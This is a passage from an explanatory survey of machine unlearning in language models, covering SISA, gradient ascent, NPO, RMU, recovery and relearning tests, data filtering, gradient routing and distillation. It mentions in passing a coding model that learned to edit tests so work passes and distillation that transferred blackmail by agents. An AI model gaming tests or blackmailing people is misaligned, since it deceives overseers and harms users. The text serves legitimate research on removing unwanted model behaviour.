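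Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 0.01 and 20% of retraining runs produce a model that writes the call. Then between about 17% and 23% of unlearning runs must produce such a model.

Because $R$ can be any set of weights, the definition covers every test that someone could run on the model, including probes of its representations and the time it takes to relearn something. A model that met it would therefore pass the tests that distinguish removal from suppression. But the definition doesn't require the model to fail on the forget set. A retrained model may get some of those examples right because it learned enough from other data. Only the extra that came from training on the example has to go, which for an example $x$ is its memorisation score:

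$$\text{mem}(x)=\Pr[\text{right on }x\mid\text{trained with }x]-\Pr[\text{right on }x\mid\text{trained without }x]$$

A photograph of a cat labelled "chair" has a high score because nothing else in the data would lead a model to that answer, while an ordinary photograph of a cat has a score near zero.

### Retraining only the affected part

Exact unlearning is possible for a developer who plans for it before training. The method of Bourtoule and colleagues is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

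1. Split the data into shards, with each example in only one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between the models.
3. Feed each shard to its model in slices, and save the weights before adding a new slice.
4. Combine the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote.
5. To forget an example, go back to the weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there, without the example.

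The result is exact because the other models were never trained on the example. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, a single request could take as little as 1/510 of the time of full retraining, but the saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the harder ImageNet photographs, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast. Accuracy there fell by about 19 points because each model was trained on too little data, but starting from a network already trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points.

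In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge such methods rarely practical for today's language models, because they need a special training process and far more storage. They also can't be applied to a model that has already been trained in the usual way. Unwanted habits are harder still to remove, because the examples that taught them are unlikely to all be in one shard. If 100 such examples are spread at random across 20 shards, each shard has only a 0.6% chance of containing none, so the developer would have to retrain nearly everything.

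### Untraining and unlearning

A model may keep a behaviour even if a developer perfectly deletes the examples of it that they have found. Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining, which the standard definition describes, undoes the effect of training on particular examples. Unlearning removes the whole behaviour or concept that those examples represent, including what the model learned about it from other examples.

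They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes that a model classifies perfectly. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still gets the two circles right because the remaining data include several other circles, but it gets the star wrong because fewer other stars remain. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", the model gets every circle and star wrong, including those that were never in the forget set, and still classifies the other shapes correctly.

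In the notation above, let $S^{\text{full}}$ be all the training examples that show the behaviour, and let $S$ be the sample of them that the developer has. Untraining aims to produce the model $A(D\setminus S)$, while unlearning aims to produce $A(D\setminus S^{\text{full}})$. The two goals are the same only if the developer's sample is complete.

Alignment usually needs unlearning rather than untraining. Suppose a coding model learned from 10,000 sample solutions to edit tests, and a developer has found 200 of them. A model retrained without those 200 would still pick up the habit from the other 9,800, so untraining could succeed perfectly and leave the habit in place. Triantafillou and colleagues make the general point that if a model hasn't memorised any of the examples individually, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged.

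A complete list of the examples to forget seldom exists. If a model must forget a withdrawn library call, for instance, any file written before the withdrawal might contain it. Researchers who work on someone else's model often can't see its training data, so their forget sets may include examples it never trained on. In reinforcement learning, it is hard even to define retraining without the bad examples, because the model wrote them itself and would have gone on to write different ones if they had been left out. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that some general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, come from so many examples that their definition of unlearning has no natural subset to leave out.

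An unlearning method therefore has to generalise from a sample, which is hard for methods designed for untraining. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which such methods failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, instead want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the retraining standard with a precisely specified forget set, and to call other goals by whatever name fits, such as suppression, editing or refusal. Their main reason is that a goal such as "forget how to help with bombs" depends on a policy. Someone has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them, and the training data doesn't determine the answer.

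They also object to the evidence of unlearning that researchers accept. Many tests count any failure to give the reference answer as forgetting, so a model that refuses every question on a topic gets a perfect score. A model retrained without the data would often give fluent guesses, some of them partly right. They respond to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for comparison by saying that researchers can use a stand-in, such as the last checkpoint from before the data was added, or claim only to have suppressed the knowledge.

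That is good advice whichever terms people adopt, and the two papers agree that anyone claiming unlearning should state which model the result is supposed to match. For alignment, though, the retraining standard can be too strict, because it also requires the model to lose any wider skill it learned only from the forget set. A developer who wants a model to stop editing tests would rather keep whatever programming ability it learned from the same solutions.

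### Four training objectives

Most unlearning methods for language models fine-tune the existing model on a forget set $S$, usually together with a retain set $K$, which in practice is a small sample of what the model should keep. The methods differ mainly in what they train the model to do on the forget set.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. It minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

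where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer $y$. This loss has no floor, since the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Reducing the answer from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3. Reducing it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by another 2.3, and so on forever, although the answer has practically gone.

Gradient ascent reverses the push of supervised training, which has size $1-p$ for an answer with probability $p$. The push is 0.5 when the answer has a probability of 50% and 0.99 when it has a probability of 1%. It therefore approaches full strength as it stops being useful, and it keeps changing weights that other abilities share.

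*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) documents the result using TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors, and a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that had learned all of them. During gradient ascent, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and it wrote gibberish. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the model came closest to a retrained one at the sixth step, then rapidly moved away. Stopping in time would help, but the best time to stop varied between cases with no clear pattern. The cheating Qwen model that He and colleagues treated with gradient ascent broke down in much the same way.

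Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GD}}=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{K}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term rises when the model gets worse at what it should keep, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. A variant instead penalises divergence from the original model's probabilities on the retain set, as in replay. Neither version puts a lower bound on the forgetting term. On TOFU, gradient ascent with a retain term also collapsed.

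Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from DPO by leaving out the preferred answer in each pair:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big],\qquad r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, so $r$ is the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one, and $\beta$ is a setting. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of $L_{\text{GA}}$ with each example multiplied by a weight:

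$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $r$ and the weight $W$ are both 1, so the method's updates are the same size as gradient ascent's. With $\beta=1$, $W$ falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. The updates from each example therefore shrink as the model forgets it. A smaller $\beta$ weakens this effect. At $\beta=0.1$, $W$ is still 0.89 when the answer is ten times less likely, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient ascent moves the model's parameters away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

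When the task was to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed the benchmark's test of forgetting and kept most of the model's general ability. With adjusted weights on the two terms, it passed even when the model had to forget 90% of the authors. The test checks whether the probabilities of right and wrong answers differ detectably from a retrained model's. A retrained model is the right comparison, but failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none.

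NPO can slow down too early because the ratio $r$ applies to the whole answer. If each of 20 tokens becomes only 11% less likely, the whole answer becomes ten times less likely and NPO nearly stops, even though the one token that matters may still be fairly probable.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the network rather than on its answers. Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to remove hazardous knowledge. They chose one layer, where the network's representation of a text is $h_\theta(x)$, and minimised

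$$L_{\text{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{K}\,\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\|^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ is a constant that sets how far to push, and $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's representation. The first term steers hazardous text towards a meaningless point, so that later layers have little to work with. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, holds the representations of other text in place.

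Squared distances can't be negative, so this objective does have a lower bound. But there is no reason to expect a model that had never learned the material to represent it as $c\,u$, so RMU's target differs from the retraining standard. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression because it controls the model's behaviour without removing the internal traces of what it learned. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, but note growing evidence that these too may only suppress what was learned.

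### Unlearning withdrawn library calls

*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on deprecated library calls, which maintainers advise programmers to stop using and may later remove.

One example is a function that checks whether an object is close enough to its goal. When Liu and colleagues had a model complete this function five times, one completion used the deprecated call `torch.norm` and one used its official replacement, `torch.linalg.norm`. The other three measured closeness in different ways, with calls such as `torch.abs` and `torch.isclose`.

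A developer could train the model to write the replacement, which makes all other completions less likely overall. Or the developer could lower the probability of the old call without favoring any particular alternative. If the probabilities are 20% for the old call, 20% for the replacement and 60% for everything else, removing the old call and redistributing its probability in proportion gives 25% for the replacement and 75% for everything else. Raising the replacement to 95% would leave at most 5% for everything else, including good solutions.

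The study started from 145 pairs of deprecated calls and replacements in eight Python libraries. From public code, the researchers collected 65,596 functions that used a replacement, and cut each one off just before the call. Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2, with 3 billion parameters each, and DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion, then completed every function five times. A function was kept for a model only if at least one of that model's five completions contained the deprecated call. This left 76 to 81 of the deprecated calls, depending on the model, and 2,117 to 3,043 examples in each forget set. Each forget example had a partner in the retain set, with the same prompt and the model's own most frequent alternative.

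Besides the three methods already described that train on outputs, the researchers tested:

- gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model on the retain set (KL);
- training on random labels;
- DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer;
- SimNPO, a version of NPO that adjusts for the answer's length and needs no copy of the original model;
- PROD, which takes away the probability of the old call's tokens and shares it among the alternatives.

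They also ran AdaLoRA-L, an editing method that promotes the official replacement. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, in per cent:

| Method | Old call | Replacement | Other calls kept | Similarity on unrelated prompts | Programming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5 | 19.6 | – | – | 51.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.1 | 3.9 | 21.1 | 54.9 | 42.7 |
| Gradient difference | 5.4 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 96.3 | 51.2 |
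| KL | 4.0 | 13.4 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 50.6 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 16.3 | 15.8 | 0.6 |
| DPO | 10.7 | 27.6 | 36.3 | 93.8 | 47.0 |
| NPO | 13.1 | 27.4 | 36.0 | 93.0 | 53.0 |
| SimNPO | 1.6 | 0.8 | 18.9 | 49.6 | 41.5 |
| PROD | 12.9 | 14.8 | 33.5 | 78.1 | 45.7 |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing) | 0.8 | 88.0 | 5.1 | 43.8 | 4.3 |

The first two columns of figures show the share of completions that contained each call. "Other calls kept" is the share of the model's original alternatives that reappeared in five new completions. Because completions are sampled randomly, even the untouched model would not score 100% on this measure, so it is useful only for comparing methods. The programming test is HumanEval, which has 164 problems, so one percentage point is about two problems.

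Training on random labels removed the old call most thoroughly but ruined the model. In the `torch.norm` example, four of the five completions were empty. Gradient ascent and SimNPO also removed the old call almost completely, but the replacement nearly disappeared too. NPO and DPO did little damage but left the old call in more than a tenth of the completions. This is consistent with NPO's unlearning slowing early, and SimNPO's length adjustment may explain why its unlearning slowed later.

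Gradient difference best balanced forgetting and retention. It reduced use of the old call to about a sixth of its original rate and solved only one fewer problem on the programming test. Unlike on TOFU, it didn't collapse, perhaps because training was shorter and every forget example had a retain example with the same prompt.

The replacement also became more common, reaching 35% after gradient difference. It would have reached about 28% if the old call's share had been spread across all the other completions in proportion to their own shares. The retain set probably added the rest, since some of its examples contained the replacement. In the other two models, the replacement rose by only one to three points, less than a proportional split would have added.

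The ranking is also less clear-cut in those models. In StarCoder2, gradient ascent left the old call in 11% of completions and did much less damage than it had in Qwen2.5-Coder. NPO left StarCoder2's completions of unrelated prompts almost unchanged, with 99.7% similarity compared with 87.2% for gradient difference. But it left the old call in 15% of completions, while gradient difference left it in 4%.

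With AdaLoRA-L, the official replacement appeared in 88% of Qwen2.5-Coder's completions, as intended. But the model mostly stopped producing alternatives, and across the three models the score on the programming test fell by an average of 90%. This is a reason for caution about making thousands of such edits at once, but it involves only one editing method, so it doesn't prove that promoting a replacement must do this much harm. Promoting a replacement may be the right aim when a call has only one acceptable successor.

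The forgetting did extend beyond the training examples, which distinguishes unlearning from untraining. On held-back prompts, gradient difference left the old calls in 5.1%, 3.8% and 2.3% of completions in the three models, close to the rates on the prompts used in training. The effect was uneven across libraries, however. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the old calls remained in 21% of completions of held-back prompts for SciPy but only 2% for TensorFlow, although the original rates were nearly the same.

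After gradient difference, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder wrote deprecated calls more often if the deprecation came after the model's data cutoff, the date when its training data end. StarCoder2 still wrote these calls in 16.0% of completions, compared with 3.5% for calls already deprecated by the cutoff. For DeepSeek-Coder, the rates were 12.2% and 1.7%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that when a call was deprecated before the cutoff, the training data could already show its use declining and its replacement spreading, so the model had partly learned to switch. A call that was still valid at the cutoff appeared in the data only as good practice. StarCoder2 also rarely used the replacements for calls deprecated after the cutoff on its own. They appeared in 2.3% of completions, compared with 15.4% for calls deprecated before it. A developer would probably have to teach the model these replacements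 as well as remove the old calls.

The comparison includes only three late calls for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, so it may partly reflect which libraries those calls came from. If it holds more widely, it is a problem for maintenance, because the calls a developer most needs to remove from a finished model are the ones withdrawn after it was trained.

Gradient difference took about eight hours on a single graphics processor, although these are small models. The study is encouraging on premise 5 because, for one kind of habit, developers can greatly reduce the old behaviour with little computing and little visible damage. But the researchers checked which calls appeared in the completions and didn't run the code, so a completion that avoided the old call could still be wrong.

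The study also doesn't establish that anything was removed. It has no retrained model for comparison, so by Yoon and colleagues' rule it isn't about machine unlearning. When Liu and colleagues looked inside the networks, they found that gradient difference, DPO and NPO had left the representations almost unchanged. They count this in favour of gradient difference, since it suggests a precise intervention. Forgetting a few dozen calls might well need only a small change, but these measures would look the same if the old structure were still intact and merely suppressed.

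## Whether removed knowledge stays gone, and what it takes

Premise 5 of the argument for removal is that developers can remove old structure and that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Unlearning that succeeds on ordinary prompts doesn't show whether removal is possible, so researchers test whether the knowledge is gone by trying to bring it back.

### What recovery tests can show

The easiest test is to ask the question differently. A model that no longer answers a plain question may answer when the question is reworded or made part of a story. If the new version doesn't contain the answer, a correct response means the model must still have the knowledge, unless it guessed. A lucky guess is more likely when there are only four options or when the tester tries many versions. If the model still fails to answer, that is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because someone else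 may find a version that works.

Repeating the same question can be enough to recover removed knowledge. Many benchmarks score only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, but chat models usually pick tokens partly at random. If a model gives a supposedly forgotten fact in 2% of its randomly sampled answers, the benchmark will probably miss it, yet by the earlier formula for coverage, the fact has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 answers. *Leak@k* reports that sensitive information reliably resurfaced under repeated sampling after almost all existing unlearning methods.

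A probe can find an answer that the network still encodes but never gives, as *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) explains. But a probe is trained on labelled examples and may learn to recognise right answers from their wording. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that multiple-choice accuracy can similarly depend on spurious correlations.

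Relearning is the most demanding test, and the most relevant for a model whose weights anyone can download. But the new training may simply teach the facts again. One solution is to compare the model with one that never learned them, as described earlier.

Deeb and Roger proposed another solution in 2024. After a model has unlearned a set of facts, they retrain it on some of them and test it on the others, chosen so that they can't be guessed from the first group. Zheng and colleagues used the same logic with their invented people. In Deeb and Roger's tests, retraining restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) calls this definitive proof that the facts were never removed. That seems right for the methods Deeb and Roger tested, because the retraining data didn't contain the answers.

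Removed knowledge can also return without an attacker. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore unknowingly restore what the developer had tried to remove.

### High benchmark scores and altered questions

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard benchmark with altered questions. Microsoft Research presented the study in November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). Gupta and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about all 200 of TOFU's invented authors. To make it forget two of them, they used four methods: NPO, its variant SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers.

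A second model then rewrote the 40 questions about those two authors in eight styles, such as role play or an appeal to authority, and revised the versions that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Benchmark score for forgetting | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
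| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

A benchmark score near 1 means that TOFU's statistical test detected no difference between the unlearned model and a retrained one, but with only 40 questions, the test can easily miss a real difference. SimNPO's score was almost perfect, yet its model leaked only 13 percentage points less often than the model before unlearning.

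The leak rates are probably too high, though. A person who judged ten replies without seeing the automatic judge's scores agreed with it on seven. In two of the other three, the automatic judge had counted an invented answer as a leak. For example, one reply said an author's father and mother were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. A model that had never seen these authors would also invent such answers, but the study didn't run the same test on one. The rates therefore don't show what share of the facts survived.

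Some individual replies are more convincing. After NPO, the model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, which no model could have guessed. The study is therefore good evidence that a near-perfect score doesn't guarantee forgetting, but weak evidence of how much knowledge remains. It also covers only one small model and two fictional people, whom the model had learned about through brief fine-tuning. Knowledge learned from thousands of web pages may behave differently.

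Plain questions in seven other languages produced leaks in 2.95% of cases. For these questions, Gupta and colleagues counted a reply as a leak only if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the table.

In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) used real texts and three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and found that unlearning often works by reducing a model's attention to the important words in a question. Prompts that emphasised those words recovered an average of 51% of the lost answers about news stories and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books, 17 and 15 percentage points more than the researchers' baseline. The researchers tried many combinations of words for each question, which raised the chance of recovering an answer by luck. Recovery also varied widely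 between unlearning methods, and was only 9.5% on news stories after RMU.

### How unlearned models hide what they know

Altered questions can show that knowledge has survived, but not how it is hidden. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied this in published models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported their figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

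The test was WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with hacking. When the models had to choose a letter, some scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

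In some of the models, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger, setting off activity that disrupted the rest of the computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. After gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the right answer instead seemed to form partway through the network before later layers suppressed it. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. The rest of the network must have kept those answers, because so few neurons could hardly have supplied them.

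This counts against classing gradient ascent and NPO as removal. It also fits an explanation by Li, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*. They argue that unlearning lowers an answer's probability in the easiest way, which is often to turn weights that had no part in the answer into new suppressors of it. Later training can easily disturb these suppressors, and then the answer returns.

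Their method, FDCU, tries to block that route. It first estimates how much each weight contributes to the unwanted answer $y$:

$$A_i=\theta_i\,\frac{\partial\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}$$

A positive value means that the weight supports the answer. The method then scales down the ordinary unlearning gradient $g_i$ for weights that it should leave alone:

$$\Delta\theta_i\propto\frac{1}{1+\alpha f_i}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\beta h_i}\cdot g_i$$

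Here $f_i$ is the weight's Fisher value on the data to be kept, and $h_i$ is 1 if $A_i$ is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how strict the two limits are. With $\beta=9$, for example, a weight that did not support the answer would move only a tenth as far, so most of the change has to come from weights that did support it.

After FDCU, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 29.8% on the cybersecurity questions, and retraining it on a fifth of the forget set raised its score only to 31.0%. But this may have been too weak a test, because even after gradient ascent, retraining raised the same model's score only from 37.4% to 45.1%, whereas it raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 35.4% to 59.6%.

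Xiao and colleagues look instead at the directions in which a model's representations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between texts, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and retraining quickly changes them back. In their approximation, the share of the change along direction $k$ that retraining reverses in $T$ steps is

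$$\text{recovery}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction, it will have reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

A more durable method should therefore work on the minor directions. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the representations before calculating the unlearning loss. CIR, the earlier method from 2025, removes dominant components from the gradient instead. Xiao and colleagues tested both on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using Deeb and Roger's test and retraining on 80% of the forget set. MLP Breaking, in the table below, is an unlearning loss that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction.

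| Method | Cybersecurity after unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Assuming guessing scores 25%, retraining after RMU restored about nine tenths of the original model's advantage over guessing. Retraining after MCU and CIR together restored about a fifth, and the model lost almost no general knowledge. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU did little by itself.

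These results suggest that developers may be able to remove knowledge from a finished model, but they don't establish that anyone has. The researchers tested each method against only limited retraining, and Xiao and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the material. A developer who needs more certainty can avoid creating the structure, keep it in a separate part of the network, or rebuild the model without it.

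### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

Data filtering keeps the unwanted knowledge out from the start:

1. Decide which topics the model should not learn.
2. Screen the pretraining text with a cheap filter, and pass doubtful documents to a more accurate classifier.
3. Leave out the documents that the classifier flags.
4. Pretrain the model from random weights on the rest.

In a 2025 test of this approach, models with 6.9 billion parameters were trained without text on dual-use biology, knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons. The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safety measures added after pretraining have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes current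 unlearning methods as failing after a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and adds that models aren't organised in a way that suits removing specific knowledge precisely.

A filtered model with this kind of resistance can still be taught the topic, since it has the general skills that help it learn. It can also use the missing information if someone puts it in the prompt. 300 million tokens is about 1/20,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining data, and an attacker with much more data and the money to train on it might still succeed.

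Filtering adds only the computation needed for screening if the developer is about to pretrain a model, but a developer who has already trained one would have to repeat pretraining. Filtering also requires the developer to know in advance what to leave out and to find nearly all of it, since the model will be trained on any dangerous document the classifier misses.

Filtering may also be counterproductive for some kinds of behaviour. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding toxic text to pretraining can make toxicity easier to control later. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on different proportions of clean and toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text represented toxicity in a way that was less entangled with other features. They also achieved a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability when the researchers adjusted the models' internal activations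 during text generation.

That is a reason not to filter out everything unpleasant, but it isn't evidence that removal lasts. The adjustment suppresses toxicity only while someone applies it, and anyone with the weights can leave it off. A model also has to know what an insult is to avoid writing one, but it doesn't need to know a weapon recipe to avoid giving it out. Some exposure therefore makes sense for a disposition that the provider can keep under control, but it is safer to leave dangerous knowledge out of an openly released model.

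### Confining knowledge to removable parts

A third possibility is to let the model learn the material but control where in the network it learns it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking the gradient. In its simplest form, the update to weight $\theta_j$ from a text $x$ becomes

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,m_j(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

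where the mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if that weight may learn from the text and 0 if it may not. The whole network still helps to predict the next token, so the mask affects only learning. Their unlearning procedure has three steps:

1. Expand the network by adding new neurons to some layers.
2. During training, route the unwanted material to the new neurons by reducing how much the original ones learn from it.
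3. Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on ordinary data to repair any damage.

One test of the method used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the unwanted material. After deletion, the model was nearly as resistant to relearning that material as a model that had never seen it. The method also worked on a model with 0.7 billion parameters.

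One advantage over filtering is that the developer doesn't have to label everything. In a separate experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal representations. Related words the researchers hadn't routed, such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", became associated with the same position, an effect they call absorption. If absorption also happens with dangerous knowledge, what the model learns from unlabelled documents on a topic would tend to go into the removable part, whereas a filter would let those documents train the whole model.

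Anthropic and its collaborators later developed the idea with selective gradient masking (Anthropic, 2025), which lets only the removable weights change when the model learns dangerous material. Restoring the knowledge after removing those weights took seven times as much retraining as it did after ordinary unlearning.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of several topics its own removable module. Their method, GRAM, adds a small group of neurons for each topic to every layer. On virology text, for example, the model predicts using both its general weights and the virology module, but training updates the module more often than the general weights and sometimes freezes the general weights completely. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without each one.

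In the main test, models with 800 million parameters were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four topics, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed its topic almost as well as filtering the topic out of the training data, and the model resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data. But after an ordinary unlearning method, fine-tuning restored the model nearly to the level of one trained on all the data.

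When the researchers hid the labels on half of the data, GRAM had a clearer advantage and removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. Filtering treated unlabelled virology as general text, whereas GRAM trained on it with all the modules switched on, so the virology module could still absorb much of it.

Separate modules may not need to be part of pretraining. Roland and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on top of a filtered model, with one for each topic. In the main test, the adapters did about as well as GRAM. They did worse when several were switched on together and when labels were missing.

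Cloud and colleagues also tried routing on a strategy rather than on knowledge. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent to go to two kinds of squares on a grid, and confined each behaviour to its own module. Deleting one module steered the agent towards the other kind of square, even though the researchers had labelled only a small share of the training data. Routing worked better than filtering the data. A grid is far simpler than a coding task, but the result suggests that developers could keep a habit such as editing tests removable, as long as they can recognise some examples of it during training.

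### Rebuilding a model from its outputs

Filtering and routing both require preparation before pretraining, but distillation can start from a finished model. It trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. The student learns to behave like the teacher but doesn't have to build the same internal structure.

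A 2025 experiment isolated the effect of the starting weights. The researchers pretrained one model on everything and another, the oracle, on everything except the unwanted topic. They then trained two student models to match the oracle's outputs, one starting from the first model's weights and the other from random weights.

Both students ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle. When fine-tuned on the missing topic, however, the student with inherited weights relearned it quickly, while the one with random weights relearned it slowly, at about the same rate as the oracle. No test of ordinary outputs could have told the two students apart, so this is the clearest demonstration here that models can behave the same yet retain different amounts of old structure.

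In practice there is no oracle, so the method uses an unlearned model as the teacher:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method until the behaviour disappears from the outputs.
2. Copy the model and partly randomise the copy's weights.
3. Train the copy to match the unlearned model's outputs on ordinary text.

Randomising works much like the shrink-and-perturb reset that Ash and Adams used for warm-started networks:

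$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

At $\alpha=0$, the student keeps all the old structure, and at $\alpha=1$ it starts from scratch. A higher value makes the removed knowledge harder to relearn, but restoring the abilities worth keeping then takes more training. On small language and arithmetic tasks, partly randomised students resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute.

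One of the researchers later became pessimistic about unlearning that takes little compute, arguing that removing an ability durably means rebuilding the structure it shares with other abilities. On this view, a method must damage the weights enough, but that alone doesn't make the removal durable. The argument explains why light unlearning so often fails, but it doesn't prove that a clever method must fail too. The 2026 results with CIR suggest that choosing directions carefully can improve durability without rebuilding everything.

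The same researcher is more hopeful about the extra computing required. Developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If they unlearned the unwanted material before distilling, the smaller model might never acquire the structure behind it, and much of the extra computing would be work they had already planned to do.

For dispositions, that depends on whether the teacher's outputs are free of the trait. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) notes that distillation has transferred negative emotion, blackmail by agents and political censorship between models. Filtering out the documents that obviously show the trait doesn't always prevent this. These teachers still had the traits, so the finding doesn't contradict the oracle experiment. But a teacher that has only partly unlearned a trait might pass on some of it through answers that look harmless.

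### How much computing durability takes

The methods that best withstand relearning are mostly the ones that need the most computation. Unlearning the deprecated library calls took eight hours on one processor, for small models. Retraining the larger Olmo 3 model on filtered data would mean repeating its 47 days of training, which used far more hardware. If the 60–80% figure for distillation held for a model of that size, which nobody has shown, rebuilding it that way would take about 28 to 38 days.

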